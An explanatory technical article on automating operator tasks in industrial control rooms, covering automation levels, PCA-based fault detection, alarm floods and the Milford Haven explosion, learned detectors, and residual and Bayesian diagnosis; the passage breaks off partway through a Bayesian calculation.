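# Automating detection, diagnosis, planning and execution in industrial control rooms

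## The operator's task, its four stages and the levels of automation

Small crews of operators run refineries, chemical plants and power stations from industrial control rooms. For most of a shift, automatic controllers hold the plant near its targets while the operators watch and adjust. The work is harder when something breaks, because the operators have to notice that the plant is departing from normal, find out why, decide what to do and then do it. Engineers have been automating parts of this work for decades. Alarms and automatic shutdowns came first, followed by software that suggests causes or leads a crew through a procedure. The most recent addition is AI agents, which are systems, usually based on a language model, that choose actions and issue them through an interface.

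Plants automate partly for safety and partly to save money. In *Adaptive Automation*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), O'Hara and Higgins (2020) note that operators find some tasks difficult, that automation may reduce workload and human error, and that staff are expensive. One estimate they quote puts wages at well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. Approved crew sizes are already falling. According to *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026), the NRC has approved three operators for up to twelve reactors in NuScale's small-reactor design. O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons for keeping people in the control room: some decisions have consequences too serious to leave to a machine, some tasks lack the sensors needed to automate them, designers do not foresee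 every event, and somebody has to cope when the automation fails.

### What the operator sees and may change

In a modern chemical plant, the operator sits at a desk of screens. Some show schematics of the plant's vessels, pipes, pumps and valves, with live readings of temperature, pressure, level and flow. Others plot those readings over the past hours or list the active alarms. The operator can also radio field operators, who can inspect the machines in person. Older nuclear stations have walls of gauges, switches and lit tiles instead, but these provide much the same kind of information. Nearly all of it comes from sensors, so if no instrument measures a bearing's vibration, the operator can't tell from the desk that the bearing is worn until some other reading changes.

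From the desk, the operator can change a controller's target, switch the controller to manual and position its valve directly, and start or stop motors. The operator cannot normally change the limits at which the plant shuts itself down, and needs permission to bypass the shutdown equipment.

Three layers of automatic equipment work beneath the operator. The basic control system holds temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their targets in normal running. It repeatedly compares each reading with its target and moves a valve or changes a motor's speed to close the gap. It does this so well that it can hide a fault. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a leaking tank under automatic level control. As long as the controller can pump in enough water, the level stays right and the operators may not know there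 is a leak. When the controller can no longer keep up, they have to work out quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed.

The alarm system compares readings with limits outside the normal range. When a reading crosses its limit, a tone sounds and a new line appears on the alarm list, but the alarm itself changes nothing in the plant. Alarms are the only layer that protects the plant solely through the operator. A single fault can upset so many readings at once that it causes an alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive in a short time than the operator can deal with.

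The safety instrumented system is the layer below the alarms. It is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the operator or the basic control system does. An automatic protective shutdown, of one machine or the whole plant, is called a trip. Nuclear stations have their own version of the system, the reactor protection system, and engineers there call a rapid shutdown of the reactor a scram. Trips are safe but expensive because production stops, and restarting has its own risks. Much of the operator's work in a disturbance is correcting the problem after the first alarm and before a trip.

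### One disturbance from start to finish

Suppose a reaction in a chemical plant gives off heat, and pump A drives cooling water through a jacket around the reaction vessel. Pump B, which is identical, is on standby. Both draw water through the same strainer. One night the coupling between pump A's motor and the pump shaft breaks. The motor keeps turning, and the screen still shows the pump as running.

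*Detection.* The flow of cooling water collapses. The flow controller opens its valve wider, to no effect, and shortly afterwards a low-flow alarm sounds. The operator has detected the disturbance once he recognises that the alarm is new and real. He might see the flow curve start to fall before the alarm sounds, or he might miss the alarm among twenty others.

*Diagnosis.* Low flow can come from a failed pump, a clogged strainer, a closed valve or a broken flow meter. The vessel's temperature is climbing, so the meter is probably right. The pressure just after the pump has dropped, which counts against a closed valve further down the line, because that would have raised it. The motor is drawing much less current than usual, as it would with no load. But a clogged strainer could produce similar readings, so he sends a field operator to look, and she reports that the motor is spinning and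 the pump shaft is still.

*Planning.* The cause determines which plans can work. A clogged strainer would have starved pump B as well, but with a broken coupling the operator can start pump B. He can also reduce the feed of raw material so that the vessel heats more slowly, or shut the process down in an orderly way before the safety instrumented system does so abruptly. He estimates how long he has until the temperature reaches the trip limit, checks that pump B is not out for maintenance, and decides to start it and keep the feed reduced until cooling returns.

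In the execution stage, the operator cuts the feed. He puts the flow controller in manual and returns its valve to a normal position, because the controller drove it wide open as the flow fell. He starts pump B, opens its discharge valve, isolates pump A and stops its motor, and then watches the flow. If it does not recover, he has to go through the stages again with less time.

Real operators do not always follow this order. An experienced one might start pump B at once and look for the cause afterwards, because there is little to lose by trying. The stages are still worth separating, because a machine can take over any one of them without the others.

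### The four-stage model

The separation into four stages comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they sorted the functions a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each class can be automated to any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine all four at different levels. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging each choice first by its effect on human performance, then by factors such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

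US nuclear regulation uses a similar list with different names. Choi and Kim trace the NRC's four operator tasks to the 2000 model, and the two sets of terms correspond as follows.

| Stage | Parasuraman and colleagues | NRC guidance | Example of automation in a nuclear plant, after O'Hara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Information acquisition | Monitoring and detection | An alarm system |
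| Diagnosis | Information analysis | Situation assessment | A computerized operator-support system, which assesses the plant's condition |
| Planning | Decision and action selection | Response planning | A computer-based procedure that reads plant data, works through the logic of the steps and recommends a course of action |
| Execution | Action implementation | Response implementation | Software that issues a sequence of control commands |

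The match is weakest in the first row. Information acquisition, taken literally, covers only gathering the readings, whereas the NRC's monitoring and detection also includes judging whether the plant is operating correctly. An alarm system makes a crude version of that judgement each time it compares a reading with a limit. Choi and Kim merge the first two stages in their scheme because designers typically deploy automatic monitoring and automatic assessment together. For a control room, it seems better to keep the stages separate, because the low-flow alarm alerted the operator to the cooling failure but did not help him distinguish a broken coupling from a clogged strainer.

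The NRC's list also has a fifth item, interface management, which covers finding the right screen and arranging information on it. The operator does this to carry out the other four tasks, and it adds no step to the response. A machine can help here too, e.g. by calling up the display that suits the current situation.

### From ten levels to five

The stage says which part of the work a machine does. The level of automation says how much of that part it does.

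Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. In the wording that later authors mostly use, the computer gives no help at level one. It offers a full set of options at level two, a short list at level three and a single recommendation at level four. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven upwards it acts without asking. At level seven it always tells the human afterwards, at level eight only if asked, and at level nine only if its own rules require it. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

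Most discussions of a control room need fewer than ten steps. O'Hara and colleagues looked at the automation in existing and planned nuclear plants and classified it into five levels, adapting a scheme that Charles Billings drew up for aircraft. The table shows the division of work at each level and illustrates it with a version of the pump changeover.

| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does | Changing over to pump B |
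|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Nothing | Performs every task | The operator starts the pump and works each valve |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Performs the others | The operator starts pump B, and the machine opens the discharge valve when the pressure is high enough |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when the operator directs or approves it | Monitors closely, approves actions, and may intervene with commands that the machine follows | The machine prepares the changeover and waits until the operator presses a button |
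| 4. Operation by exception | Acts by itself except in defined situations | Must approve critical decisions and may intervene | The machine changes over by itself, but waits for approval if it would also have to cut the feed |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Performs every task | Monitors, and acts as a backup if that is necessary, feasible and permitted | The machine changes over and cuts the feed, and the operator reads about it on the screen |

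O'Hara and Higgins add that at level five, operators normally cannot disable the system, though they may be able to start it by hand. A reactor scram works this way because some actions have to happen faster or more dependably than a person can manage. O'Hara and colleagues accept that a machine should start those actions on its own, though they hold that people should generally be in charge of the automation.

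These five levels appear in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), which contains the criteria NRC staff use to evaluate control-room equipment. Choi and Kim describe the scale as the NRC's current reference for automated functions. From here on, "level" means one of these five.

The term "exception" is used in two senses. Choi and Kim use it for a machine that announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time, which is level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. O'Hara and colleagues use it for a machine that acts freely in ordinary cases but must obtain approval for critical ones. If the operator is busy and does not answer, the first machine goes ahead, while the second does not take the critical action. From here on, "operation by exception" is used in O'Hara and colleagues' sense.

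The wording of the scale also suits execution better than the other stages, since "consent" most naturally means consent to an action, but it can be applied to the earlier stages with a little interpretation. In manual detection, the operator scans the screens himself. In autonomous detection, a machine monitors all the readings and reports what it finds. A diagnostic aid that lists likely causes and leaves the operator to choose among them is an example of shared operation. Choi and Kim assign roughly the same level to a procedure system that recommends steps but cannot carry them out. In diagnosis by consent, the machine would name one cause and wait for the operator to confirm it before anything further happened. In diagnosis by exception, the machine would go on to planning without confirmation, except in cases that the designers had marked as doubtful.

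### A profile instead of a single level

A single number describes a system badly when its level of automation differs between stages. Choi and Kim see this as the main limitation of the ten-level scale, which cannot describe a system that analyses information automatically but leaves all action to people. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, make the same criticism from experience at Airbus, and rate each stage separately from 0 to 5. They try this on the Arrival Manager, a tool that works out the landing sequence at an airport. Its four ratings average 2.5 but range from 0 to 5. It gets a 3 for acquiring information, a 5 for analysing it, a 2 for decisions, because it preselects advice that the air traffic controller must approve, and a 0 for execution, because the controller still gives the instructions to the aircrew.

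Two systems for the pump example show what such a profile means for the person at the desk. The first is a monitoring program that has learned how all the readings in the plant normally move together, and that flags any departure. Its profile is:

- detection: autonomous
- diagnosis: manual
- planning: manual
- execution: manual

On the night of the broken coupling, the program might flag the falling flow well before it reaches the fixed alarm limit. This gives the operator more time, but he still does everything after the first stage himself. He has to rule out the strainer, choose between pump B and a shutdown, and work the valves, so he stays in practice at these tasks. He no longer does the watching, which leaves him vulnerable if the program misses something. He also needs a way to tell whether a flag reflects a real fault or a drifting sensor.

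The second system is an automatic changeover sequence, with the opposite profile:

- detection: manual
- diagnosis: manual
- planning: manual
- execution: by exception

Here the operator has to notice the loss of flow on the trend display, find the cause, decide that a changeover is the answer and select it on the screen. That selection ends the planning stage, and the machine then works alone. It checks the valves, starts pump B, waits for pressure, opens the discharge valve and stops pump A. It halts for the operator's approval only in cases such as when the pressure fails to build and the next step would be to shut the process down. The automated sequence spares him steps in which he could slip if hurried, but it does not correct a wrong diagnosis. If the real problem is the strainer, the machine will still carry out the changeover quickly and without error, and the operator has to recognise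 from the pressure reading that the fault lay in his plan rather than in the machine.

The older layers of the plant also have automation profiles. An ordinary alarm system automates only detection. A safety instrumented system runs from detection to execution without a human in between, but only for a short list of dangerous conditions, and it does almost no diagnosis. High temperature leads to the same shutdown whether a coupling broke or a strainer clogged, because engineers chose the response when they designed the plant. The system can be fully autonomous because its task is so narrow. An AI system that is meant to find the cause and pick a suitable response has a broader task, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

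Profiles can also change while the plant is running. In an example from O'Hara and colleagues, a computerized procedure normally operates by consent, executing a set sequence of steps and then stopping for the operator. In some circumstances operators may prefer to control each transition between steps themselves, which moves the same equipment down to shared operation. Automation that changes in response to events, such as a rise in the operator's workload, is called adaptive automation.

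### Degree of automation

Four separate levels make it awkward to rank systems, so researchers who compare many of them use the degree of automation, a combined measure that rises when the level at any stage is higher or when the machine takes over a later stage. Adding a module that suggests causes to the monitoring program raises its degree of automation, because diagnosis moves from manual to shared. Letting the changeover sequence run without approval also raises its degree, because the level of execution is higher. O'Hara and Higgins use the term more loosely, for any shift in the division of work between operator and machine, and define adaptive automation as a change in the degree of automation while the system is running.

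The ranking is clear when one system is at least as automated as another at every stage and more automated at one or more. It is less clear when each system is more automated than the other at a different stage. The changeover sequence acts at a later stage than the monitoring program, which would give it the higher degree, but the monitoring program has the higher level at the stage it automates. The definition gives no way to weigh a later stage against a higher level. Experiments are needed to establish whether the measure predicts how well people perform, both in normal running and after the automation fails. The measure cannot replace the profile, because two systems of similar degree may leave the operator with quite different work.

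## Detection: noticing that the plant is departing from normal

The broken coupling in the earlier example was easy to detect because the flow of cooling water collapsed and set off an alarm. Many faults develop slowly, or the controllers compensate for them, so the operator needs help to notice a small departure from normal. The oldest method compares each reading with a fixed limit. Multivariate monitoring checks whether many readings still move together as they normally do, and forecasting estimates whether a reading will soon reach its alarm limit. With each method, earlier warning brings more false alarms.

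### Fixed alarm limits

A high-temperature alarm must sound early enough for the operator to act before the trip. Suppose a reaction vessel trips at 100 °C and heats up by half a degree a minute when cooling is lost. If the operator needs 12 minutes to find the cause and start the standby pump, the alarm must sound at 94 °C or below. A lower limit would give the operator more time, but it would be closer to normal operating temperatures, so harmless swings would set off the alarm more often. The 94 °C limit also gives enough time only if the vessel heats no faster than the engineer assumed. At two degrees a minute, it would leave the operator three minutes.

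A reading that hovers around its limit can make an alarm sound and clear dozens of times an hour. Engineers call this chattering and prevent it with hysteresis: the alarm becomes active when the reading reaches the limit L, but clears only when the reading drops a distance h below L. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses this rule for the 22 alarms of a simulated chemical plant on which it tests AI agents. With L at 94 °C and h at 2 °C, a temperature that wanders between 93 and 95 °C produces one alarm, which stays on. A time delay, which requires the reading to stay beyond its limit for some seconds before the alarm sounds, also removes brief spikes, but it delays every real warning by the same amount.

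Each alarm also has a priority, so that the operator knows which to deal with first. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, a pump trip has priority 1 and an off-specification product has priority 3. Priority can also determine who is notified and when. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a plant that cools a particle detector with liquid argon, where staff are notified of critical alarms at any hour and of non-critical ones only during business hours.

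The main weakness of fixed limits is that each one applies to a single reading. In O'Hara and colleagues' example of the leaking tank, the controller keeps the level right, so a level alarm doesn't go off. The tank needs more water than usual to hold that level, but somebody can notice this only by comparing the inflow with the other readings.

### T² and Q

Multivariate monitoring makes that comparison automatically. The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which process plants have used since about the early 1990s. A simple example uses two readings, the opening of the cooling-water valve and the flow of cooling water, which normally both rise when the vessel needs more cooling. We first subtract from each reading its average in normal running and divide by its standard deviation, which measures the usual size of its swings. The results, v and f, each have an average of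 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. In this example, the correlation between them is 0.9.

PCA replaces v and f with new combinations that are uncorrelated with each other, and ranks these by how much of the normal variation they carry. With two positively correlated readings, the combinations are simply the sum and the difference, each divided by √2:

- t₁ = (v + f)/√2, with variance (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9
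- t₂ = (v − f)/√2, with variance (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1

So t₁ carries 95% of the variation. It rises and falls with the cooling load. What remains, t₂, measures how far the valve and the flow disagree, and in normal running it stays small. The monitoring program keeps t₁ as its model of normal behaviour and treats t₂ as what the model leaves unexplained. It then computes two statistics:

- T² = t₁²/1.9 = (v + f)²/3.8
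- Q = t₂² = (v − f)²/2

T² is large when the plant has moved unusually far along its normal pattern, and Q is large when the readings break that pattern, even if each reading looks modest by itself. With many readings, the model keeps the leading components t₁ to tₐ, whose variances are λ₁ to λₐ, and T² becomes t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₐ²/λₐ. Q becomes the sum of the squared gaps between the standardised readings and the values that the kept components reproduce. Keeping every component would make Q unnecessary, but T² would then divide by some tiny variances, and measurement noise would dominate it.

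If the readings follow a bell curve, T² exceeds 6.6 in 1% of samples during normal running, and Q exceeds 0.66 in 1%. The table applies those limits to four situations.

| Situation | v | f | T² (limit 6.6) | Q (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | +1.0 | +0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Unusually heavy cooling load | +3.0 | +3.0 | **9.5** | 0 |
| Worn pump, with the controller holding the flow at its average | +1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | **1.1** |
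| The same wear at an earlier point | +1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A low-flow alarm cannot catch the fault in the third row, because the flow is exactly average. The valve is open wider than usual, but in normal running it is at least that far from its average in roughly one sample in seven, so only the combination of flow and valve position is unusual. The second row may not be a fault. The plant might just be working hard on a hot day, so when T² is high, it makes sense to check the production plan before looking for a breakdown. Neither statistic detects the wear in the last row.

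A working monitor differs mainly in size. Vyas and Mercangöz feed theirs 42 readings, including the outputs of all eight controllers, which can show when a controller is masking a fault by compensating for it. They fitted the monitor to 3,040 samples of simulated normal running and kept 23 components, which account for 95.6% of the variation. They set the limit for each statistic at the theoretical 99th percentile or the 99th percentile of the training samples, whichever was larger. For T², the theoretical value was 42.1 and the sample value was 67.9. Their normal runs included deliberate disturbances, such as a change in the cooling-water temperature, which do not follow a bell curve. The theoretical limit would have classed more than 1% of their normal data as abnormal.

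Neural networks can do the same job without assuming that the relationships between readings are linear. An autoencoder compresses the readings into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct them, and its reconstruction error is used in place of Q. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which works on sequences. It predicts how the readings will continue and flags an anomaly when the measurements differ significantly from the prediction.

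### Forecasting an alarm

A forecast estimates when a reading will hit its limit. The simplest one divides the gap between the reading and the limit by the current rate of change. If the vessel is at 84 °C, the alarm is set at 94 °C and the temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, the estimate is 20 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor calculates this figure, but they describe it as a short-range indicator, not a validated prediction of when the plant will trip.

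Caution is justified because the rate comes from noisy readings. If the true rate is between 0.3 and 0.7 degrees a minute, the alarm could be anywhere from 14 to 33 minutes away. A straight-line estimate is also wrong when the rate changes. A reaction that gives off heat usually speeds up as it gets hotter, so the alarm comes sooner than estimated. A controller that is gradually correcting for the disturbance may prevent the alarm altogether. Forecasting products are designed to improve the estimate by learning from the plant's history how such episodes tend to develop.

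### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

By construction, 1% of normal samples cross a 99th-percentile limit. A monitor that takes a sample every half minute takes 2,880 a day, so chance produces about 29 crossings a day for each statistic. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a preprint from Argonne National Laboratory, Blakely (2026) does the same conversion and mostly reports results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. He points out that the percentage means little without the number of decisions. In his tests, the LSTM network gave about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample, so it raised far fewer false alarms at the same rate.

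One remedy is to wait for several crossings in a row. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor confirms a fault only when T² or Q has been above its limit for three consecutive samples, which delays confirmation by at least a minute. If samples were independent, the chance of three normal ones in a row crossing the limit would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the 29 daily false alarms would fall to about one a year.

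Successive plant samples are not independent, though, because a vessel that is unusually warm now will still be unusually warm in half a minute. Suppose that after one crossing the next sample also crosses with a probability of 80%. The 29 crossings then arrive in about six clusters a day, and 64% of the clusters last for three samples or more. That leaves nearly four false alarms a day, more than a thousand times as many as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. Because the theoretical rate can be so wrong, an engineer has to count false alarms on the plant's own records.

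Even infrequent false alarms can far outnumber real ones, because real faults are rare. Suppose a plant has two real events a month, and its detector catches 95% of them and raises one false alarm a day. In 30 days it gives 1.9 real alarms and 30 false ones, so about 6% of its alarms are real. Catching every event would leave that share at about 6%. To make half the alarms real, the plant would have to cut false alarms to about one every 16 days.

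A detector with those figures may still be worth having. If the operator can dismiss a false alarm in two minutes, false alarms take up an hour of his time a month, and in return he gets early notice of nearly every event. The bigger problem may be that after 16 false alarms, he is likely to spend less than two minutes checking the next alarm.

### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

A real disturbance can set off an alarm flood. Each alarm in the flood may be reasonable by itself, because engineers designed it with one piece of equipment in mind.

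The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm that morning started a fire and upset several units. While the operators were trying to restore them, one outlet valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it for hours and overfilled the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That was one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read and judge them, let alone act on them.

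The alarm flood was one of several causes. In its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would still have had a false valve reading, but they would have had more chance to ask why liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it. An overview of the flows could have shown them that imbalance.

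The usual targets for alarm rates now come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, the standard of the International Society of Automation. ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as very likely acceptable and about 300 as the most one can manage, or roughly one and two every ten minutes. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and sets a target of less than 1% of the time in flood. EEMUA 191 regards fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. The rate at Milford Haven was about 250 per ten minutes.

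These targets are rules of thumb, and a daily average can hide bursts of alarms. A plant with 140 alarms a day meets the target for the daily average even if 100 of them arrive within 15 minutes. The targets still help in judging a new detector. One that adds 29 false alarms a day uses up nearly a fifth of an operator's acceptable daily total.

Plants reduce the number of alarms by rationalising them. A team of engineers and operators reviews each configured alarm and records what it warns of, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it and what happens if the operator does nothing. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the team removes the alarm, though the system can still record the event. The team sets the priority of each remaining alarm according to the time available and the consequences of not responding. Rationalisation mostly reduces the everyday alarm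 load, but it also stops trivial alarms from sharing the highest priority with urgent ones.

Even well-chosen alarms flood the operator when a large machine trips, so the alarm system also needs to suppress some of them. It can hide alarms that follow inevitably from a known event. When a compressor trips, for example, the operator sees the trip but not the dozen low-flow and low-pressure alarms it causes. The system can also hide alarms that are meaningless in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped. Shelving, one of the ISA-18.2 features in use at the ICARUS plant, lets the operator manually hide a nuisance alarm for a limited time.

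### Learned detectors on simulated and real plants

Most evidence for learned detectors comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant with five main units that James Downs and Ernest Vogel published in 1993. Researchers test detectors on it because it offers labelled faults, about 20 in the usual data set, and because companies rarely release their own records. But its data are too clean, and *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that they remain essentially deterministic even with artificial noise added. The paper also notes that the performance of learned methods is still largely unvalidated on real industrial data.

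Better data have started to appear. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published what they describe as the first collection of real chemical-process data for this purpose, including labelled records from a running process at the chemical company BASF. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) then tested 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two pilot-scale distillation processes at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those that researchers usually report for the simulation. No method was best throughout, and the ranking changed with the process and the choice of score. In a summary of the results, Hartung and colleagues add that simple techniques such as PCA often performed as well as or better than the more complex models.

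Blakely's comparison supports the same conclusion, under conditions closer to a control room's. He ran 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on records from a real liquid-sodium test loop. He had altered both data sets to represent cyberattacks, and he allowed each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best neural detector flagged at least 89% of the disturbed samples for two of the seven disturbances on the simulation, but no more than about 12% for any disturbance on the real loop. The best classical detectors, including PCA, flagged essentially every disturbed sample for six of the seven disturbances on the simulation and seven of the nine on the loop.

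Blakely's percentages count samples, so a detector that flags only one disturbed sample in ten may still alert the operator within minutes. It would seldom do so under a rule that requires three crossings in a row. The two plants also differ in ways other than one being real and the other simulated, so the comparison cannot show that simulation caused the gap. In addition, the loop was running steadily nearly all the time. Still, Hartung and colleagues studied ordinary process faults in different plants and also found that good scores on the simulation did not carry over.

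In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), PCA monitoring missed every small fault that the researchers introduced into one of ten simulated plants running side by side, but methods that allow for curved relationships between readings detected them. Simple detectors have performed better on real plants so far, though a plant whose readings have strongly curved relationships may need a more complex one. For most plants, it therefore seems sensible to start with PCA and switch to a more complex detector only if it performs better on the plant's own records.

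Commercial products already go further than these tests. In April 2026 the control-system maker Honeywell released an assistant that uses a plant's history and language models to warn operators of coming alarms. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would normally have occurred, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). ControlRooms, a Texas company, says its system flags anomalies before conventional alarms sound and is running at more than 30 plants, in a press release published by Chemical Online as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (2026).

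Both are vendors' claims, and the tests by Hartung and colleagues and by Blakely cover methods of the same general kind, not these products. Five to ten minutes of warning would be valuable, since in the cooling example a field operator needs about that long to walk to the pump and look at the coupling. But an average lead time does not show how many alarms came without a prediction, or how many predictions were not followed by an alarm, and Honeywell's announcement gives neither number. The second number becomes hard to measure once operators act on the predictions. If an operator cuts the feed and the alarm never sounds, nobody can tell whether he prevented it or the prediction was wrong. A buyer can avoid this problem by running the product for a few months without showing operators its predictions, then comparing them with the alarms that occurred.

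### What goes wrong at this stage, and how to check

Every detector misses some faults. Plant staff can estimate how much a detector misses by replaying records of the plant's past faults through it, and by adding small artificial faults to find the size at which detection begins. For example, the worn pump in the table goes undetected until the valve is about 1.15 standard deviations wider open than usual. Running detectors that measure different things also helps. Blakely found that a detector that scores how fast readings change can overlook a sensor frozen at a wrong value, because its readings change less than a healthy sensor's, while detectors that compare levels catch it easily. The fixed alarms and the safety instrumented system should stay in place because they do not depend on the learned model.

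*Ignored alarms.* If 94% of a detector's alarms are false, an operator who ignores them all is usually right. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but also delays the real ones, so it helps to make each alarm quick to check first. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor ranks the readings by how much each contributes to T² and Q. If the screen shows this list, the operator can see that the valve and the flow disagree, and check the flow meter against an independent reading such as the vessel's temperature. The plant should also count how many alarms turn out to be real. Weak signals can go to an engineer's daily report instead of the alarm list.

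Suppose the alarm system hides the low-flow alarm whenever pump A is stopped, on the assumption that pump B has taken over. If pump B fails to start, the operator needs that alarm but won't see it. A safer rule hides the alarm only once a measurement confirms that pump B is delivering water. Engineers can test such rules on simulated upsets, including some with a second failure, and look for cases where the hidden alarm was the only warning. Operators also need to be able to call up a list of every alarm that is currently suppressed or shelved, and to review it at the start of a shift.

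*Drift after plant changes.* A detector learns what was normal when the data were collected. If engineers fit a larger cooling-water valve, the same flow needs a smaller opening, and Q will stay high although nothing is wrong. A change of product can have the same effect. The Tennessee Eastman simulation has several operating modes with different product mixes, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a detector trained in one mode is not guaranteed to work in another. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) takes account of which product the plant is making. Training on all modes together is simpler and stops the detector from flagging every rare mode as a fault, but Blakely notes that it makes the model of normal operation less precise.

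The obvious check is to retest the detector after every change of equipment, product or control settings, and retrain it if necessary. But if a pump has been wearing slowly for a year, a detector retrained on the latest data will accept the wear as normal. Someone who knows the plant therefore has to confirm that it was healthy during the new training period, and the old model should run beside the new one for a while so that engineers can investigate any disagreements.

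## Diagnosis: finding the cause

A low-flow alarm alerts the operator to a cooling problem, but he still has to find the cause. Other alarms may not help much. The broken coupling can set off alarms for the flow, the valve position and the vessel's temperature, but they may not go off in the order of cause and effect. An alarm with a tight limit on a distant reading may go off before one with a loose limit on the reading closest to the fault.

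Different faults can also produce the same alarm. The table shows how four faults that can each cause a low-flow alarm would affect the other readings on the cooling circuit.

| Fault | Pressure just after the pump | Motor current | Vessel temperature some minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken coupling | Low | Low | Rising |
| Clogged strainer | Low | Low | Rising |
| Closed valve further down the line | High | Low | Rising |
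| Flow meter reading too low | Slightly low | Slightly high | Falling |

The vessel cools in the last row because the controller responds to the false reading by opening the valve, which raises the real flow. But the temperature hardly changes in the first minute, so it doesn't help with the diagnosis yet. The operator can't distinguish the broken coupling from the clogged strainer by these readings, however long he watches them. He needs new information, such as the pressure between the strainer and the pump, which falls if the strainer clogs but not if the coupling breaks. A diagnostic aid that receives only the readings in the table can't distinguish the two faults either, no matter how sophisticated it is.

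### Contributions and residuals

The easiest diagnostic aid to obtain is the list of each reading's contribution to Q, which is a by-product of detection. For the worn pump in the earlier example, the valve opening was 1.5 and the flow was 0. The model reproduces both as 0.75, so each is off by 0.75 and contributes 0.75², or 0.56. Because the contributions are equal, the operator cannot tell from them which reading is abnormal.

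A third reading that normally moves in step with those two would help. If one of the three sensors drifts and the model keeps a single component, the drifting sensor accounts for 67% of Q and the others for 17% each. Contributions are less useful when the pump is at fault, because the pump is not one of the readings. The valve that compensates for the fault may then show the largest contribution, and the operator has to work back from the valve to the pump.

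Engineers can model the equipment more directly by writing down physical relations that should hold and calculating how far the readings depart from them. These departures are called residuals. For the leaking tank, one residual is the inflow minus the outflow minus the rate at which the contents grow. If 50 litres a minute flow in, 47 flow out and the level is steady, the residual is 3 litres a minute. If each flow meter has a random error of about 0.5 litres a minute, the residual's random error is about 0.7, so 3 is too large to be noise. A leak of one litre a minute would be hard to distinguish from noise in a single sample.

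An inflow meter that reads 3 litres too high would give the same residual as the leak. The manufacturer's pump curve can distinguish the two. It gives the expected flow at a given pressure, and the difference between that and the metered inflow is a second residual. A leak changes only the tank balance residual, a worn pump changes only the pump curve residual, and a bad inflow meter changes both. This method needs an instrument at each point in the equations, and someone has to update the equations when the plant changes. If a fitter installs a larger impeller and nobody enters the new curve, the aid will report a fault in a healthy pump.

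### A Bayesian example

Residuals are often ambiguous, and some faults are much more common than others. A Bayesian network accounts for both. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which engineers enter how common each fault is and how likely each observation would be if that fault were present. The network outputs a probability for each fault.

Suppose a low-flow alarm has two possible causes, a pump fault with a probability of 0.8 and a fault in the flow meter with a probability of 0.2. A field operator clamps a portable meter to the pipe and finds normal flow. Portable meters make mistakes too, so this result has a probability of 0.1 if the pump has failed and 0.9 if the plant's own meter has failed. Multiplying gives:

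- pump fault: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- sensor fault: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

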